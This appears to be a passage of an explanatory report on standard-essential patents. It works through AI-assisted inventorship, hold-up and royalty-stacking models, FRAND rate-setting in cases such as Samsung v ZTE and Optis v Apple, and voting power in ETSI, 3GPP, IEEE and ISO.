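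Lawyers disagree about how much the new guidance changes. Garg and Chagoya Cortés (2026), in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*, call it a significant policy shift. Rich and Borella (2025) see only a shift in emphasis towards granting patents, because both versions of the guidance interpret the same court decisions. Rich and Borella seem right about the law, since guidance to examiners can't change what a court will require. But the patent office presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors. A firm that names its engineer may well get a patent on the pilot pattern and discover that the patent is weak only years later, when a manufacturer it has sued demands the engineer's notebooks and the system's logs.

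If no human conceived the pattern, nobody can validly patent it. The firm can still contribute it, and 3GPP can still adopt it, but the firm has few other ways to control its use. ETSI owns the copyright in its standards, and a published contribution can't remain a trade secret. Once published, the pattern is no longer new, so nobody else can later patent it, and manufacturers can use it without paying unless an earlier patent covers it. The firm's engineers might still invent and patent a better circuit for reading the pilots, but that patent wouldn't be essential if other circuits could read them too.

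## The bargaining power of a patent that cannot be designed around

Suppose instead that the engineer did conceive the pilot pattern, so the firm owns a valid essential patent on it. How much a phone maker will pay for a licence depends largely on when the two sides negotiate, because the industry can choose another pattern until 3GPP adopts this one and is locked in afterwards.

Economists compare the two situations by looking at what each side would get if the talks failed. Let v be the technique's advantage over the next best option before adoption. If the pattern saves the maker $0.10 per phone compared with the best free alternative, v is $0.10, and a licence creates that much gain for the two sides to divide. If the owner's share is β, the royalty is βv. With equal bargaining skill, β is 0.5 and the owner gets $0.05 per phone.

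After adoption, a maker without a licence loses the $0.10 and must also pay the switching cost, s. It must redesign and retest its phones and persuade network operators to support a different pattern. Suppose this costs $5 per phone. A licence now saves the maker v + s, so the royalty rises to β(v + s), or 0.5 × $5.10 = $2.55. That is 51 times the earlier royalty, although the pattern is no better and the firm is no more skilled at bargaining. Hold-up means charging more than a technique is worth because users can no longer switch away from it.

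The royalty rises by βs, which doesn't depend on v. A pattern twice as good would raise the later royalty by only $0.05, whereas doubling the switching cost would raise it by $2.50. A pattern no better than a free rival would earn nothing before adoption and $2.50 afterwards. Technical quality may help a design get into the standard, but after that the royalty depends mainly on the cost of switching.

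The maker's profit also limits the royalty. A maker that earns only $3 per phone before royalties would stop selling phones rather than spend $5 on switching. It has $3 to lose if the talks fail, so the royalty is half of that, $1.50.

*Standard Setting, Patents, and Hold-Up* (Farrell, Hayes et al., 2007) traces the problem to a gap between economic commitments and later commercial negotiations. If the firm and the maker had agreed on $0.05 before adoption, the switching cost would not have mattered. A FRAND promise doesn't close the gap because it doesn't set a price. *Much Ado About Hold-Up* (Contreras, 2019) points out that a patent owner that has made the promise may still ask for more than its technical contribution is worth, and the manufacturer may have little choice but to use the standard.

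### Doubtful patents and injunctions

The calculation above assumes that everyone knows the patent is valid. Lemley and Shapiro (2007), in *Patent Holdup and Royalty Stacking*, dropped that assumption and modelled a maker that is already selling its product when the patent owner approaches. If the owner sues and wins, the court issues an injunction, an order to stop selling the product.

In their main example, the patented feature is worth $1 per unit, the maker earns $10 per unit on the whole product, and the two sides bargain equally well. Suppose the owner has a 40 per cent chance of winning in court. Without hold-up, the royalty would be 0.4 × 0.5 × $1 = $0.20. But if the maker loses, it must spend $0.20 per unit on a redesign, and it loses 10 per cent of its lifetime sales while the product is off the market. The redesign adds $0.04 to the royalty and the lost sales add $0.18, bringing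 it to $0.42. Most of the overcharge comes from profits on parts of the product that the patent doesn't cover.

A maker can instead redesign while the case is still in court. It then pays for the redesign even if the patent turns out to be invalid, which raises the royalty too. When the patent is certain to be valid, the model gives the same result as β(v + s).

Negotiating early solves only part of this problem. A manufacturer that designs its product to avoid a doubtful patent gives up the feature for certain, although a court might have let it use the feature for free. If the owner has an even chance of winning in court, the early royalty can therefore be $0.50 when the patent's strength justifies only $0.25. Early disclosure removes hold-up when the patent is certainly valid or the feature has an equally good free alternative, but in standards work it won't fully protect manufacturers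 from the owners of weak patents.

Lemley and Shapiro give an example from outside standards. The maker of the BlackBerry paid $612.5 million in 2006 to settle a patent suit under threat of an injunction, after a jury had awarded about $33.5 million. The award covered only past use and the settlement also covered future use, but Lemley and Shapiro thought that future royalties would explain only part of the difference. Their research was funded by Apple, Cisco, Intel, Micron, Microsoft and SAP, all of which sell complex products. The article states that its conclusions are the authors' own.

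### When many owners charge at once

A phone maker needs licences from every owner of an essential patent. The combined royalties can become so high that the owners themselves would earn more if the total were lower, an effect known as royalty stacking. Lemley and Shapiro showed this with a model in which demand falls in a straight line as the price rises.

Suppose a phone costs $100 to make, nobody will pay more than $400, and each $1 increase in price reduces sales by 1,000. A single maker sells the phones at the price that earns it the most profit. Each of n owners holds a patent that the maker can't avoid, and sets its royalty per phone independently. When an owner raises its royalty by $1, the maker raises the price by $0.50 and sells 500 fewer phones. The owner gains $1 on each phone still sold but loses its royalty on the 500 lost sales. The gain and loss are equal when every owner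 charges $300/(n + 1), where $300 is the difference between the highest price anyone will pay and the cost of production.

| Separate owners | Royalty to each | Total royalty | Price of a phone | Phones sold | Owners' combined income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $150 | $150 | $325 | 75,000 | $11.25 million |
| 2 | $100 | $200 | $350 | 50,000 | $10 million |
| 3 | $75 | $225 | $362.50 | 37,500 | $8.44 million |
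| 9 | $30 | $270 | $385 | 15,000 | $4.05 million |

With three owners, the maker sells half as many phones as it would if one company owned all three patents. Each owner ignores how its royalty reduces the other two's sales. The owners, the maker and its customers would all be better off if the owners agreed on a total royalty of $150.

Owners can reach such an agreement through a patent pool, which licenses many companies' patents together. In 2005 six companies offered a joint licence for Wi-Fi that started at $0.55 per product and fell to $0.05 for the largest volumes. But an owner may earn more by staying out and charging separately. Lemley and Shapiro cite a study of nine pools, some of which were missing half to two-thirds of the eligible companies.

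The model probably exaggerates the problem in mobile phones. In the model, patent owners act alone, whereas four companies held three-quarters of the patent families declared essential to the main 3G standards. Several of the large owners also made phones and exchanged licences with each other. Lemley and Shapiro had seen estimates that 3G royalties could reach 30 per cent of a phone's price, but these added up the owners' demands before any exchange. In 2018 Alexander Galetovic, Stephen Haber and Lew Zaretzki estimated that the licence fees companies actually collected were a little over 3 per cent of the value of the phones sold. That figure leaves out licences that companies exchanged. Hartline and Barblan (2016), in *Debunking the Royalty Stacking Theory*, argued that none of the predicted harm to competition had appeared in 3G and 4G.

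### The evidence on hold-up

If hold-up discourages manufacturers from investing, products that rely on essential patents should improve slowly. Galetovic, Haber and Levine (2015), in *An Empirical Examination of Patent Hold-up*, tested this with American price data, mostly from 1997 to 2013. The prices were adjusted for quality, so a phone that doubled in capability at the same price counted as cheaper. Prices fell faster for products that depend heavily on shared standards, such as phones, computers and televisions, than for any others in the US economy. Prices fell more slowly for products such as cars, which involve many patents but few essential ones. Prices rose in electricity distribution, which the paper treats as a textbook case of hold-up.

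According to Compass Lexecon (2022), an economic consultancy, defenders of the theory reply that nobody can observe what would have happened without hold-up. Phones might have improved even faster. Galetovic and colleagues tried to answer this objection in two ways. They compared only products built on fast-improving computer chips, and found that prices again fell faster for those that relied on essential patents. They also tested the effect of *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), in which the US Supreme Court ended the near-automatic grant of injunctions to patent owners who won in court. If injunctions had been holding back products that relied on essential patents, the prices of those products should have started to fall faster than other prices after 2006. The researchers found no such effect.

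This is good evidence against the claim that hold-up badly slowed innovation in phones and computers. It is less useful for judging whether owners overcharge. Suppose hold-up added 5 per cent to the price of every phone. A price that would have fallen from $400 to $200 would instead fall from $420 to $210, also a fall of half. A steady overcharge moves money from makers and buyers to patent owners without changing how fast prices fall. The *eBay* test has a further weakness, because owners could still seek injunctions abroad or ask a US trade agency, which the ruling didn't bind, to block imports.

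Other critics question whether βv is the right benchmark royalty. Suppose two firms each spend $10 million on equally good pilot patterns. Neither pattern has an advantage over the other, so v is zero and neither firm would earn a royalty to cover its research. Elhauge (2008), in *Do Patent Holdup and Royalty Stacking Lead to Systematically Excessive Royalties*, argued that stacking tends to produce royalties at or below the best rate for society. Sidak (2008), in *Holdup, Royalty Stacking, and the Presumption of Injunctive Relief for Patent Infringement*, added that a reasonable royalty should reflect the benefit manufacturers get from being able to wait and see whether a technology succeeds after its owner has paid to develop it. His objection that Lemley and Shapiro gave the patent owner all the bargaining power is less convincing, since their 2007 model allows any division of that power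 and uses an equal one in its examples.

These objections affect how much of the $2.55 counts as an overcharge, but not the prediction that the firm can get more after adoption than before.

### Hold-out

Manufacturers can also take advantage of timing through hold-out, which means using the standard while delaying or refusing a licence. Epstein, Kieff and Spulber (2012) warned that if courts and regulators weaken patent owners' remedies, users will skip the licence and wait to be sued.

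Suppose a maker has sold 100 million phones with the pilot pattern and the fair royalty is $0.05 per phone, so it owes $5 million. The firm has an even chance of winning in court, and suing would cost it $3 million. If a court can award only the unpaid royalty, the firm can expect to win $2.5 million and so lose money by suing, which means the maker can safely ignore the firm's letters. Even if the firm sues and wins, the maker pays roughly what a licence would have cost at the start, plus its own legal costs.

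An injunction changes this, because the maker then risks its profits on every phone. The same remedy that protects a patent owner from hold-out also makes hold-up possible, which is why the two camps disagree so strongly about when courts should grant it. Both problems can occur in the same industry, since a small owner with a single patent is more likely to suffer hold-out, while an owner with hundreds of patents and money for lawsuits in several countries is better able to hold others up. There are also financial interests on both sides of the debate. Epstein and his co-authors disclosed that they had also offered their views to Qualcomm, a chip designer with a large licensing business.

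### What Motorola asked and what the court allowed

*Microsoft v. Motorola* (2013) allows an unusually clear comparison between the royalty a patent holder demanded and the royalty a court set. In October 2010 Motorola offered Microsoft licences to its patents on Wi-Fi and the H.264 video-compression standard. Motorola asked for 2.25 per cent of the price of each finished product, plus a licence to Microsoft's own essential patents. Microsoft sued within weeks, claiming that Motorola had broken its promise to license on reasonable terms.

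After a trial, Judge James Robart set a royalty of 3.471 cents per Xbox console for Motorola's Wi-Fi patents. Motorola had asked for $4.50 on a $200 console, about 130 times as much. Robart set a royalty of 0.555 cents per unit for the H.264 patents, which he found made only a minor contribution to the standard and to Microsoft's products. Motorola's demand would have been $11.25 on a $500 Windows computer, about 2,000 times as much.

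Microsoft never paid the 2.25 per cent that Motorola first demanded, and Motorola argued that it had expected Microsoft to negotiate. But the threat of hold-up still cost Microsoft money. Motorola sought injunctions while the case was in progress, and in May 2012 it won one in Germany against the Xbox and Windows. The American court had already barred it from enforcing any such order, but Microsoft still moved its European distribution centre from Germany to the Netherlands to protect its supplies. A jury later awarded Microsoft about $14.5 million, mostly for the cost of the move, and an appeals court upheld the award in 2015.

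### Qualcomm's licences and chips

Qualcomm owned many patents essential to mobile standards and also sold modem chips, which connect phones to the network. It sold chips only to phone makers that had licensed its patents, and it refused to license those patents to rival chip makers. The FTC sued in 2017, arguing that these practices unlawfully protected Qualcomm's position in the chip market.

In May 2019 Judge Lucy Koh ruled for the FTC. She found that phone makers had accepted unreasonably high royalties because they could not risk losing Qualcomm's chips, and that the excess worked as a surcharge on rivals' chips. Suppose a fair royalty is $5 and Qualcomm charges $12. A phone maker that buys a rival's chip for $20 then spends $32 instead of $27. The extra $7 goes to Qualcomm and leaves less for the rival to earn.

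The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the judgment in August 2020. It pointed out that phone makers paid the same royalty whichever chip they bought, so a $20 chip from Qualcomm also cost $32 in total, and the royalty did not disadvantage rivals. It held that antitrust law did not require Qualcomm to license its competitors. Phone makers might have paid too much, but they were Qualcomm's customers rather than its competitors in chips, and any breach of a FRAND promise was a matter for contract and patent law. The FTC dropped the case in 2021.

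The reversal means the FTC failed to prove that Qualcomm had unlawfully turned its patents into power over the chip market. It doesn't establish that the royalties were fair. The trial court's account suggests that the patents were only part of Qualcomm's bargaining power, because phone makers also feared losing access to its chips. The firm with the pilot pattern sells no chips, so it could not threaten to withhold them.

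### What the power can buy

Royalties are the most direct gain. On 100 million phones, a royalty of $2.55 per phone would bring the firm $255 million, while a royalty of $0.05 would bring $5 million. The firm can use the money to pay for more research and to send more engineers to later meetings.

A firm that also makes phones may prefer a cross-licence, in which two companies let each other use their patents. If it owes a competitor $2 per phone, the competitor owes it $1.50, and both sell the same number of phones, it pays only $0.50 per phone. Companies therefore have reason to want at least one patent in a standard even if they never collect a royalty on it. Such a patent gives them no protection against a patent owner that makes no products, because that owner needs no licence in return.

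A patent owner can gain more by excluding a rival than by charging it royalties, since the owner may take over the rival's sales. The FRAND promise makes it hard to exclude rivals openly, and Motorola could not enforce the injunction it had won. High royalties or long disputes may still weaken a small competitor.

A patent gives its owner indirect influence over the next standard, but no vote on it. Royalties pay for the engineers who write new contributions, and the owner has a strong reason to propose designs that keep its patented technique in use. Companies that pay the royalties have an equally strong reason to look for a way around the patent.

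To get any of these gains from a standard, somebody has to find out who is using the pattern, decide what to ask for and judge whether a refusal is serious. Suing takes a legal owner, lawyers in each country and enough money to wait for a result. Motorola's dispute with Microsoft lasted almost five years. The AI system that found a pilot pattern by searching for accuracy could do none of this. If the firm's staff never sent a demand, phone makers would go on using the pattern without paying.

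## What a FRAND promise limits and how courts set the price

When the firm sends a demand, the promise it gave ETSI limits what it may ask. The promise covers companies that make, sell, repair or use equipment. The firm may require anyone who takes a licence to offer licences to their own essential patents in return. If the firm refuses to make the promise, ETSI looks for a technique that avoids the patent, and it can stop work on the affected part of the standard if it finds none. The firm therefore gives up its right to refuse licences in exchange for having its technique included in the standard.

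A phone maker isn't a party to the agreement between the firm and ETSI, and many legal systems don't let outsiders enforce a contract. But French law governs ETSI's policy, and it lets a third party enforce a promise made for its benefit. The Court of Appeal's *Optis Cellular Technology LLC & Ors v Apple Retail UK Ltd* (2025) bases the English courts' power over these disputes on the undertaking's effect as a contract, which entitles a manufacturer to insist on FRAND terms. ETSI's policy also binds anyone who later buys the patent, so the firm can't escape its promise by selling to a company that took no part in ETSI's meetings.

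### How other bodies word the promise

ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, shares a patent policy with ISO and IEC. Under this policy, a patent holder fills in a form to offer licences free of charge, offer them on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms that may include a royalty, or decline to do either. If it declines, the standard must not contain anything that depends on the patent.

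None of these bodies defines "reasonable". IEEE tried to in 2015, when it adopted rules that excluded any value the patent gained from being in the standard. That would cut the royalty for the pilot pattern from $2.55 per phone to $0.05. IEEE also recommended considering what the invention adds to the smallest product on sale that uses it. A 1 per cent royalty is $0.20 on a $20 chip but $4 on a $400 phone. Under the same rules, an owner that had made the promise could not seek an injunction unless the manufacturer refused to take part in a court case over the terms or to obey the result, including the result of a first appeal.

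Qualcomm and several other large patent owners objected, and some declined to make the new promise for their Wi-Fi patents. IEEE then revised the rules, effective January 2023. Owners no longer have to wait for an appeal before seeking an injunction against a manufacturer that won't negotiate in good faith. The smallest product is now only one possible basis for the royalty. An owner who made the promise in 2023 was probably in a stronger position than one who made it in 2016, even if their techniques were identical.

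The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes standards for web pages, removes most of this bargaining power. Companies that join one of its working groups agree to license their essential patents without royalties. A member can exclude a particular patent, but it must do so early, normally within 150 days of the first public draft, when the group can still design around the patent. The royalty-free rule prevents hold-up because the owner can't charge royalties however expensive it becomes to switch to another technology. Some leverage remains because members may withhold the free licence from a company that won't license its own essential patents on the same terms, and because W3C's rules don't bind a patent owner that didn't join the group.

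An employer whose engineer contributed equally good techniques to ETSI and W3C would influence both standards, but could collect royalties only on the technique in the ETSI standard.

### The steps before an injunction

In Europe, competition law adds duties that the ETSI undertaking doesn't spell out. The Court of Justice of the European Union set them out in *Huawei v ZTE* (2015), after a German court asked when the owner of an essential patent abuses a dominant position by seeking an injunction.

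Under that judgment, the firm must first tell the phone maker which patent the maker is using and how. The maker must then say that it is willing to take a licence on FRAND terms. The firm must next make a specific written offer that states the royalty and how the firm calculated it. The maker must reply in good faith and without delaying tactics. If it rejects the offer, it must promptly make a written counter-offer on FRAND terms. If the firm rejects that too, the maker must provide security, such as a bank guarantee, for the phones it has already sold and those it goes on selling. The two sides may agree to let an independent third party set the royalty. Throughout, the maker may argue that the patent is invalid or isn't essential.

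A patent holder that skips its steps risks losing the injunction, though it can still claim money for past use, while a manufacturer that skips its steps loses its defence. The sequence therefore discourages both hold-up and hold-out, but it leaves national courts to decide what counts as a FRAND offer or a delaying tactic. This defence has often failed in Germany, where courts look closely at whether the manufacturer really wanted a licence. The Milan division of the Unified Patent Court (UPC), which hears patent cases for 18 EU countries, accepted a FRAND defence in November 2026.

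### Worldwide terms from a national court

In *Unwired Planet v Huawei* (2020), the UK Supreme Court confirmed that English courts can set the terms of a worldwide licence, even though they can enforce only UK patents and stop only UK sales. The court based this on the ETSI undertaking. Companies in the mobile industry normally license whole portfolios across the world, so a FRAND licence may have to be worldwide. If the manufacturer refuses the terms, the court can order it to stop infringing in the UK, so it must either pay for a worldwide licence or leave the UK market.

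Huawei objected that an English judge would in effect be pricing Chinese patents that a Chinese court might find invalid. The Supreme Court answered that the judge was interpreting a contract and wasn't ruling on foreign patents. It also held that "non-discriminatory" didn't oblige Unwired Planet to give Huawei the lowest rate it had given any other licensee.

Courts in China also set worldwide rates, so each side has a reason to sue first in the country it expects to favour it. This can bring courts into conflict, as in *InterDigital v Amazon*. According to WilmerHale's *FRAND Quarterly* (2026), Amazon asked the English court to set RAND terms, and the UPC's Mannheim division forbade it to pursue part of that claim. In February 2026 the division found that Amazon had broken the order merely by telling the English court that it reserved the right to seek damages. Mr Justice Meade, the English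 judge, complained that the UPC was creating unnecessary conflict. The division declined to impose penalties in March, and in June the companies agreed to let arbitrators decide the terms.

### Samsung v ZTE in numbers

Three courts priced the same patents at almost the same time in the dispute between Samsung and ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment. Each company needed a licence to the other's patents, but Samsung sells far more phones, so it owed ZTE the difference. Cleary Gottlieb's *Competing Global FRAND Determinations* reports that ZTE asked for $731 million, while Samsung argued for no more than $200 million. Samsung asked the High Court in London to set the terms. ZTE sued in Chongqing and Munich, and did not agree to be bound by the High Court's decision.

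Courts use two main methods to set a FRAND royalty. In the top-down method, a court estimates the total royalty a phone should bear for all essential patents and gives the patent owner its share. In the comparables method, the court starts from licences that similar companies have signed and adjusts them for differences. Oxera's *Reasserting the UK's FRAND framework* describes the usual English approach as choosing the closest licences, adjusting their rates for the parties, and roughly checking the result against the top-down figure.

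The Munich Regional Court calculated the royalty from the top down. It assumed that all mobile patents together should cost 8 per cent of a phone's price and took an average price of $170, which gives $13.60 per phone. Samsung's own expert had put ZTE's share of the relevant patents at 5.7 per cent, so ZTE's part was about $0.77. The court took off 30 per cent because Samsung sells so many phones, leaving about $0.54 per phone.

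Cleary Gottlieb's *Continued FRAND Divergence* reports that the court then subtracted $134 million for ZTE's use of Samsung's patents, leaving a balance of about $726 million. The court added 10 per cent to find the most that ZTE could fairly ask, just under $799 million. ZTE's offer of $731 million was below that limit, so the court rejected Samsung's FRAND defence and granted an injunction. Cleary Gottlieb treats the 10 per cent as ordinary leeway around a midpoint, whereas WilmerHale links it to Samsung's alleged poor conduct in the negotiations.

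The Munich court named a fair price of $640 million for five years, although it only had to decide whether ZTE's offer was acceptable. To reach that figure, the court halved the royalty on past sales, because the companies disagreed about what an earlier licence covered, and adjusted the cross-licence fee by 20 per cent. According to ip fray's *Munich I Regional Court judgment says ZTE could have demanded*, this was probably the first time a German court had proposed a specific figure as the basis for a settlement.

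In London, Meade began with the licence that ZTE had granted Apple in 2020. He raised the price because ZTE had negotiated that licence under financial pressure from US sanctions and with little experience of licensing 5G patents. Comparative Patent Remedies (2026), a patent-law blog, puts the increase at 21 per cent. Meade set the net payment at $392 million for five years.

The Chongqing court combined the methods. For older generations of mobile technology, it used a 2021 licence between Samsung and ZTE. For 5G, it combined a licence between Samsung and Nokia with a top-down calculation that put the total royalty at roughly 4.5 per cent of a phone's price for 2019 to 2023 and 8 per cent afterwards. It capped the phone price used in the calculation at $400, so a $1,000 phone bore the same royalty as a $400 one. This produced a range of $717 million to $787 million, and the court accepted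 ZTE's figure of $731 million as FRAND.

| Court | Starting point | Payment to ZTE | Years | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | ZTE's licence to Apple | $392 million | 5 | $78 million |
| Munich | 8% of the phone's price | $640 million | 5 | $128 million |
| Chongqing | Earlier licences and a total royalty | $731 million | 6 | $122 million |

Per year, the Munich court's figure is slightly higher than the Chongqing court's. The comparison is rough because the courts also disagreed about which sales and patents Samsung had already paid for.

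### Why the methods diverge

A top-down calculation depends heavily on the total royalty it assumes. If the Munich court had assumed 4 per cent instead of 8, ZTE's share before discounts would have been about $0.39 per phone. According to WilmerHale, the court cited no evidence for the 8 per cent. Comparative Patent Remedies discusses estimates of the total ranging from $3 to $16 per phone, and notes that the Munich court had elsewhere suggested 10 to 18 per cent for all the standards a phone needs, including Wi-Fi and video. On a $170 phone, that would be $17 to $30.60. In the High Court's *Samsung Electronics Co, Ltd v ZTE Corporation*, Meade also considered a top-down calculation as a cross-check, but he calculated the payment from ZTE's licence to Apple.

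Courts that use real licences don't have to guess a total, but the prices in those licences reflect the circumstances in which companies signed them. Meade refused to rely on Samsung's licences with Nokia, Ericsson and InterDigital, partly because those owners had different portfolios and partly because the threat of injunctions had probably pushed up the rates. The Chongqing court chose the Nokia licence because the companies had signed it without litigation and because Nokia, like ZTE, sells base stations. The Munich court rejected ZTE's licence to Apple because of the sanctions and ZTE's inexperience, whereas Meade had adjusted the price for the same facts.

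The judges also saw different evidence. In German FRAND cases the claimant largely controls which licences the court sees, and the Munich judges dismissed the 2021 licence and ZTE's licence to Apple as unsuitable without reading either. Meade had the 2021 licence and interpreted it as covering older 4G patents that ZTE had since declared for 5G, so Samsung didn't have to pay for those again. He also held that Samsung owed nothing for 2024, because ZTE had promised not to sue over that year. The Munich court disagreed on both points, so much of the gap between $392 million and $640 million may come from the wording of the 2021 licence.

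Small legal choices could change who won. In guidelines published later, the Munich judges concluded that they should have cut the value of ZTE's patents by 15 per cent, because state incentives encourage companies to file patent applications. The court had valued ZTE's side at about $860 million before subtracting Samsung's $134 million. A 15 per cent cut would reduce the $860 million to $731 million, the balance to $597 million and the upper limit to about $657 million. ZTE's offer would then have been too high, and Samsung's defence might have succeeded.

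### Two awards set aside in Optis v Apple

Optis, a Texas company that licenses patents, sued Apple in London in 2019 over seven patents. The English courts found all seven valid and found that Apple had infringed six, all of them essential, according to the UK Supreme Court's case page, *Optis Cellular Technology LLC and others (Respondents) v Apple Retail UK Limited*. Apple then committed to accept whatever worldwide licence the court set.

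The trial judge rejected both sides' accounting evidence and devised his own method. Solicitors Journal's *Optis v Apple* explains that he averaged figures from 19 licences, 18 of them Apple's, to estimate what Apple should pay for all owners' standard-essential patents. He gave Optis 0.38 per cent of that total. According to Bird & Bird's *The Pendulum Swings Back*, this came to $5.13 million a year for 11 years, or $56.43 million.

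In 2025 the Court of Appeal replaced this with $0.15 per device, relying heavily on a licence between Optis and Google. That came to $502 million, almost nine times as much. If Optis owned 0.38 per cent of the relevant patents, that rate would imply a total of about $39.50 per device for all owners. Linklaters' *FRAND at the UK Supreme Court* (2026) puts this total at approximately $40. Apple's phones cost far more than $170, but the total is nearly three times what Munich assumed for the average phone.

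The Supreme Court unanimously set aside both awards in *Optis v. Apple* on 2 December 2026 (McDermott, *UK Supreme Court Sets Aside Award in Optis v. Apple*, 2026). The parties had first learned of the trial judge's method from a draft of his judgment. Lord Leggatt and Lord Kitchin wrote that he "had set up the valuation task to fail" (quoted in Inquisitr, *Apple wins UK Supreme Court appeal over $502m Optis patent fee*, 2026). According to Business Quarter's *Apple overturns $502m patent licence ruling* (2026), the Court of Appeal was entitled to reject the first valuation and make its own, but relied too much on the Google licence.

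CNA's *Apple wins UK court ruling overturning $502 million patent licence award* lists two further errors, including the Court of Appeal's holding that a patent owner is entitled to the highest rate if several rates are FRAND. The argument for that holding is that an owner keeps its promise by offering any FRAND rate. The Supreme Court disagreed, and Mediafax's *Victorie importantă pentru Apple într-un proces de peste jumătate de miliard* reports that a court must choose a rate in the middle of the range. In Munich, by contrast, an owner can obtain an injunction with any offer up to the limit. On Munich's figures for ZTE, the middle and the limit differed by about $73 million.

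The Court of Appeal had also held that courts should ignore limitation periods, the deadlines (usually six years) for bringing a claim, when they set royalties on past sales. The Supreme Court held that these periods can matter, but it left in place the obligation to pay for sales since 2013, which removes part of the reward for hold-out. According to Mediafax, the obligation stands because time spent negotiating should not benefit the party that delayed the licence.

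A new judge must now set the rate, almost eight years after Optis sued. The Supreme Court's corrections rule out some answers but don't set a royalty. Leggatt and Kitchin called the exercise "inherently, both detailed and imprecise".

### Patent pools and the EU's abandoned reform

A patent pool can complicate a FRAND promise, because the company that runs the pool may never have made one to a standards body. Tesla wanted an English court to decide whether the price of a 5G licence from Avanci, which licenses many owners' patents to car makers, was FRAND. On 27 July 2026 the UK Supreme Court allowed the claim to go ahead, but it did not find that Avanci's price was too high. Solicitors Journal's *Tesla v InterDigital* explains that manufacturers can test a pool's rates even when its operator has made no such promise itself.

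In 2023 the European Commission proposed a regulation to settle more of these questions outside court. It would have created a register of essential patents, with checks on a sample of them, and required most parties to spend up to nine months in a process for determining FRAND terms before they could sue. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement between the EU's member states and Parliament. Patent owners and manufacturers still depend mainly on negotiation, private arbitration and national courts.

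### How much of the price comes from the design

These cases support the claim that an essential patent's leverage depends on institutional judgment, but technical facts determine whether the owner has anything to license. If every patent that Optis asserted had been invalid, or if Apple could have built phones without infringing them, the trial over the licence fee would have had no basis. Samsung accepted that a fair price for ZTE's patents might be as much as $200 million. The amounts in dispute were well above zero because ZTE's techniques were in the standard.

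The quality of those techniques had much less effect on the size of the payment. A share such as 5.7 per cent usually comes from counting patents, so a clever pilot pattern and a trivial one can count equally. Courts can look more closely at what a patent contributes, as the judge did with the video patents in *Microsoft v. Motorola*. But the three courts in *Samsung v ZTE* valued the same portfolio, so its technical merit can't explain why their annual figures ranged from $78 million to $128 million.

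Bargaining skill affected the price before any judge saw the case. Brick Court Chambers, a set of barristers in London, reports Meade's finding that Samsung had "pushed around" ZTE in earlier talks about its 5G patents. A more experienced team could probably have earned more from the same inventions. Meade's adjustment to the Apple licence partly made up for ZTE's weakness, so an owner may not need great commercial skill if a court corrects the price afterwards. The owner still needs people who know that a court might do this and can choose which court to use. Schulze (2026) notes in *UK judge Meade determines FRAND rate of $392m in Samsung vs ZTE* that ZTE had an injunction from Munich the day before Meade ruled. An engineering system could have designed every technique in ZTE's portfolio without knowing why ZTE's lawyers might prefer Munich to London.

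## Votes, chairs and consensus in standards committees

A company that owns no patents can still gain influence in a standards body by sending people to meetings. Its delegates can vote, delay rival designs and run for office. The company's influence depends on who may vote and how votes are combined, and even more on the officers who decide whether to hold a vote.

### Who may vote

ETSI's members have unequal votes. Under the Directives that ETSI (2026) issued in September, a company's number of votes depends on its worldwide turnover from electronic communications. A company with more than €8 billion in such turnover has 29 votes, while universities, associations and small businesses have 3 each. Companies in the same corporate group share one weighted vote, so a manufacturer gains no votes by enrolling its subsidiaries. A proposal normally passes with at least 71 per cent of the weighted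 votes cast, and abstentions don't count.

National standards organisations, not companies, vote on whether to adopt a European Standard, with weights from 3 for Malta to 29 for France or Germany. In 2022 the European Commission complained that ETSI's rules gave some corporate interests uneven voting power. The EU then changed the law so that national bodies take the main decisions on standards the Commission has requested. At ETSI, these bodies now decide whether to accept the request, approve the work items and adopt the resulting standard.

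Each 3GPP member has one vote, whatever its size, but has to earn it by attending meetings. Under the procedures in effect since 13 January (3GPP, 2026), a member can vote from the second face-to-face meeting its delegate attends, provided it hasn't missed three in a row in between. Attending three consecutive ordinary meetings, including electronic ones, also earns a vote. A member loses its vote after missing three face-to-face meetings in a row. 3GPP Highlights, the partnership's magazine, describes commitment as one of 3GPP's founding principles and attendance as the way to show it.

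A large company can gain extra votes in 3GPP by enrolling several subsidiaries, some through ETSI and others through the partner bodies in Asia or America. Since 2024 a corporate group has been allowed at most 16 votes in any ballot, and at most 8 through any one partner body. As in ETSI, a proposal needs 71 per cent of the votes cast.

In most IEEE working groups people vote as individuals, but in entity projects a company has one vote however many people it sends. IEEE 802, the committee responsible for Wi-Fi and Ethernet, uses individual voting. Anyone with a direct and material interest can attend, join a working group and become one of its officers. Newcomers usually gain a vote by attending two of the last four plenary sessions, and technical decisions need 75 per cent approval. A company that sends 20 engineers may therefore have 20 sympathetic voters, although each should vote on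 their own judgement. Under either system, the later ballot on the finished draft needs replies from 75 per cent of the balloting group and approval from 75 per cent of those who vote yes or no.

ISO's voters are countries. ISO and IEC committees have participating members, which must vote and contribute, and observers, which may comment and attend. All national bodies may vote on an enquiry draft. Under ISO's long-standing rule, the draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. An engineer can influence this ballot only through the national committee that decides their country's position.

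### Why a share of the votes isn't a share of the power

Suppose members A, B, C and D hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the votes, and a proposal needs 71 per cent. A and B have only 70 per cent between them, so they need C or D as well. Only three combinations of members can pass a proposal.

| Winning coalition | Share of votes | Members it can't do without |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 90% | A, B, C |
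| A, B and D | 80% | A, B, D |
| A, B, C and D | 100% | A, B |

The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures a member's power by counting how often a winning coalition would fail without that member. The last column of the table lists eight such cases. A and B account for three each and C and D for one each, so their shares of power are 3/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8. B has as much power as A even though it has only three-quarters as many votes, and C has the same power as D even though it has twice as many. Nothing can pass without both A and B, so each has a veto.

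These shares are very sensitive to the threshold. If it were 70 per cent instead of 71, A and B together could pass a proposal without the others, and so could A, C and D. B would lose its veto and its share would fall to 3/10, while A's would rise to 1/2.

ETSI and 3GPP count only the votes cast, so abstentions can also change the outcome. If D abstains, A and B have 70 of the remaining 90 points, or 78 per cent, and no longer need C. If B abstains, A and D can win with 50 points out of 70, so B has to vote against a proposal to be sure of stopping it.

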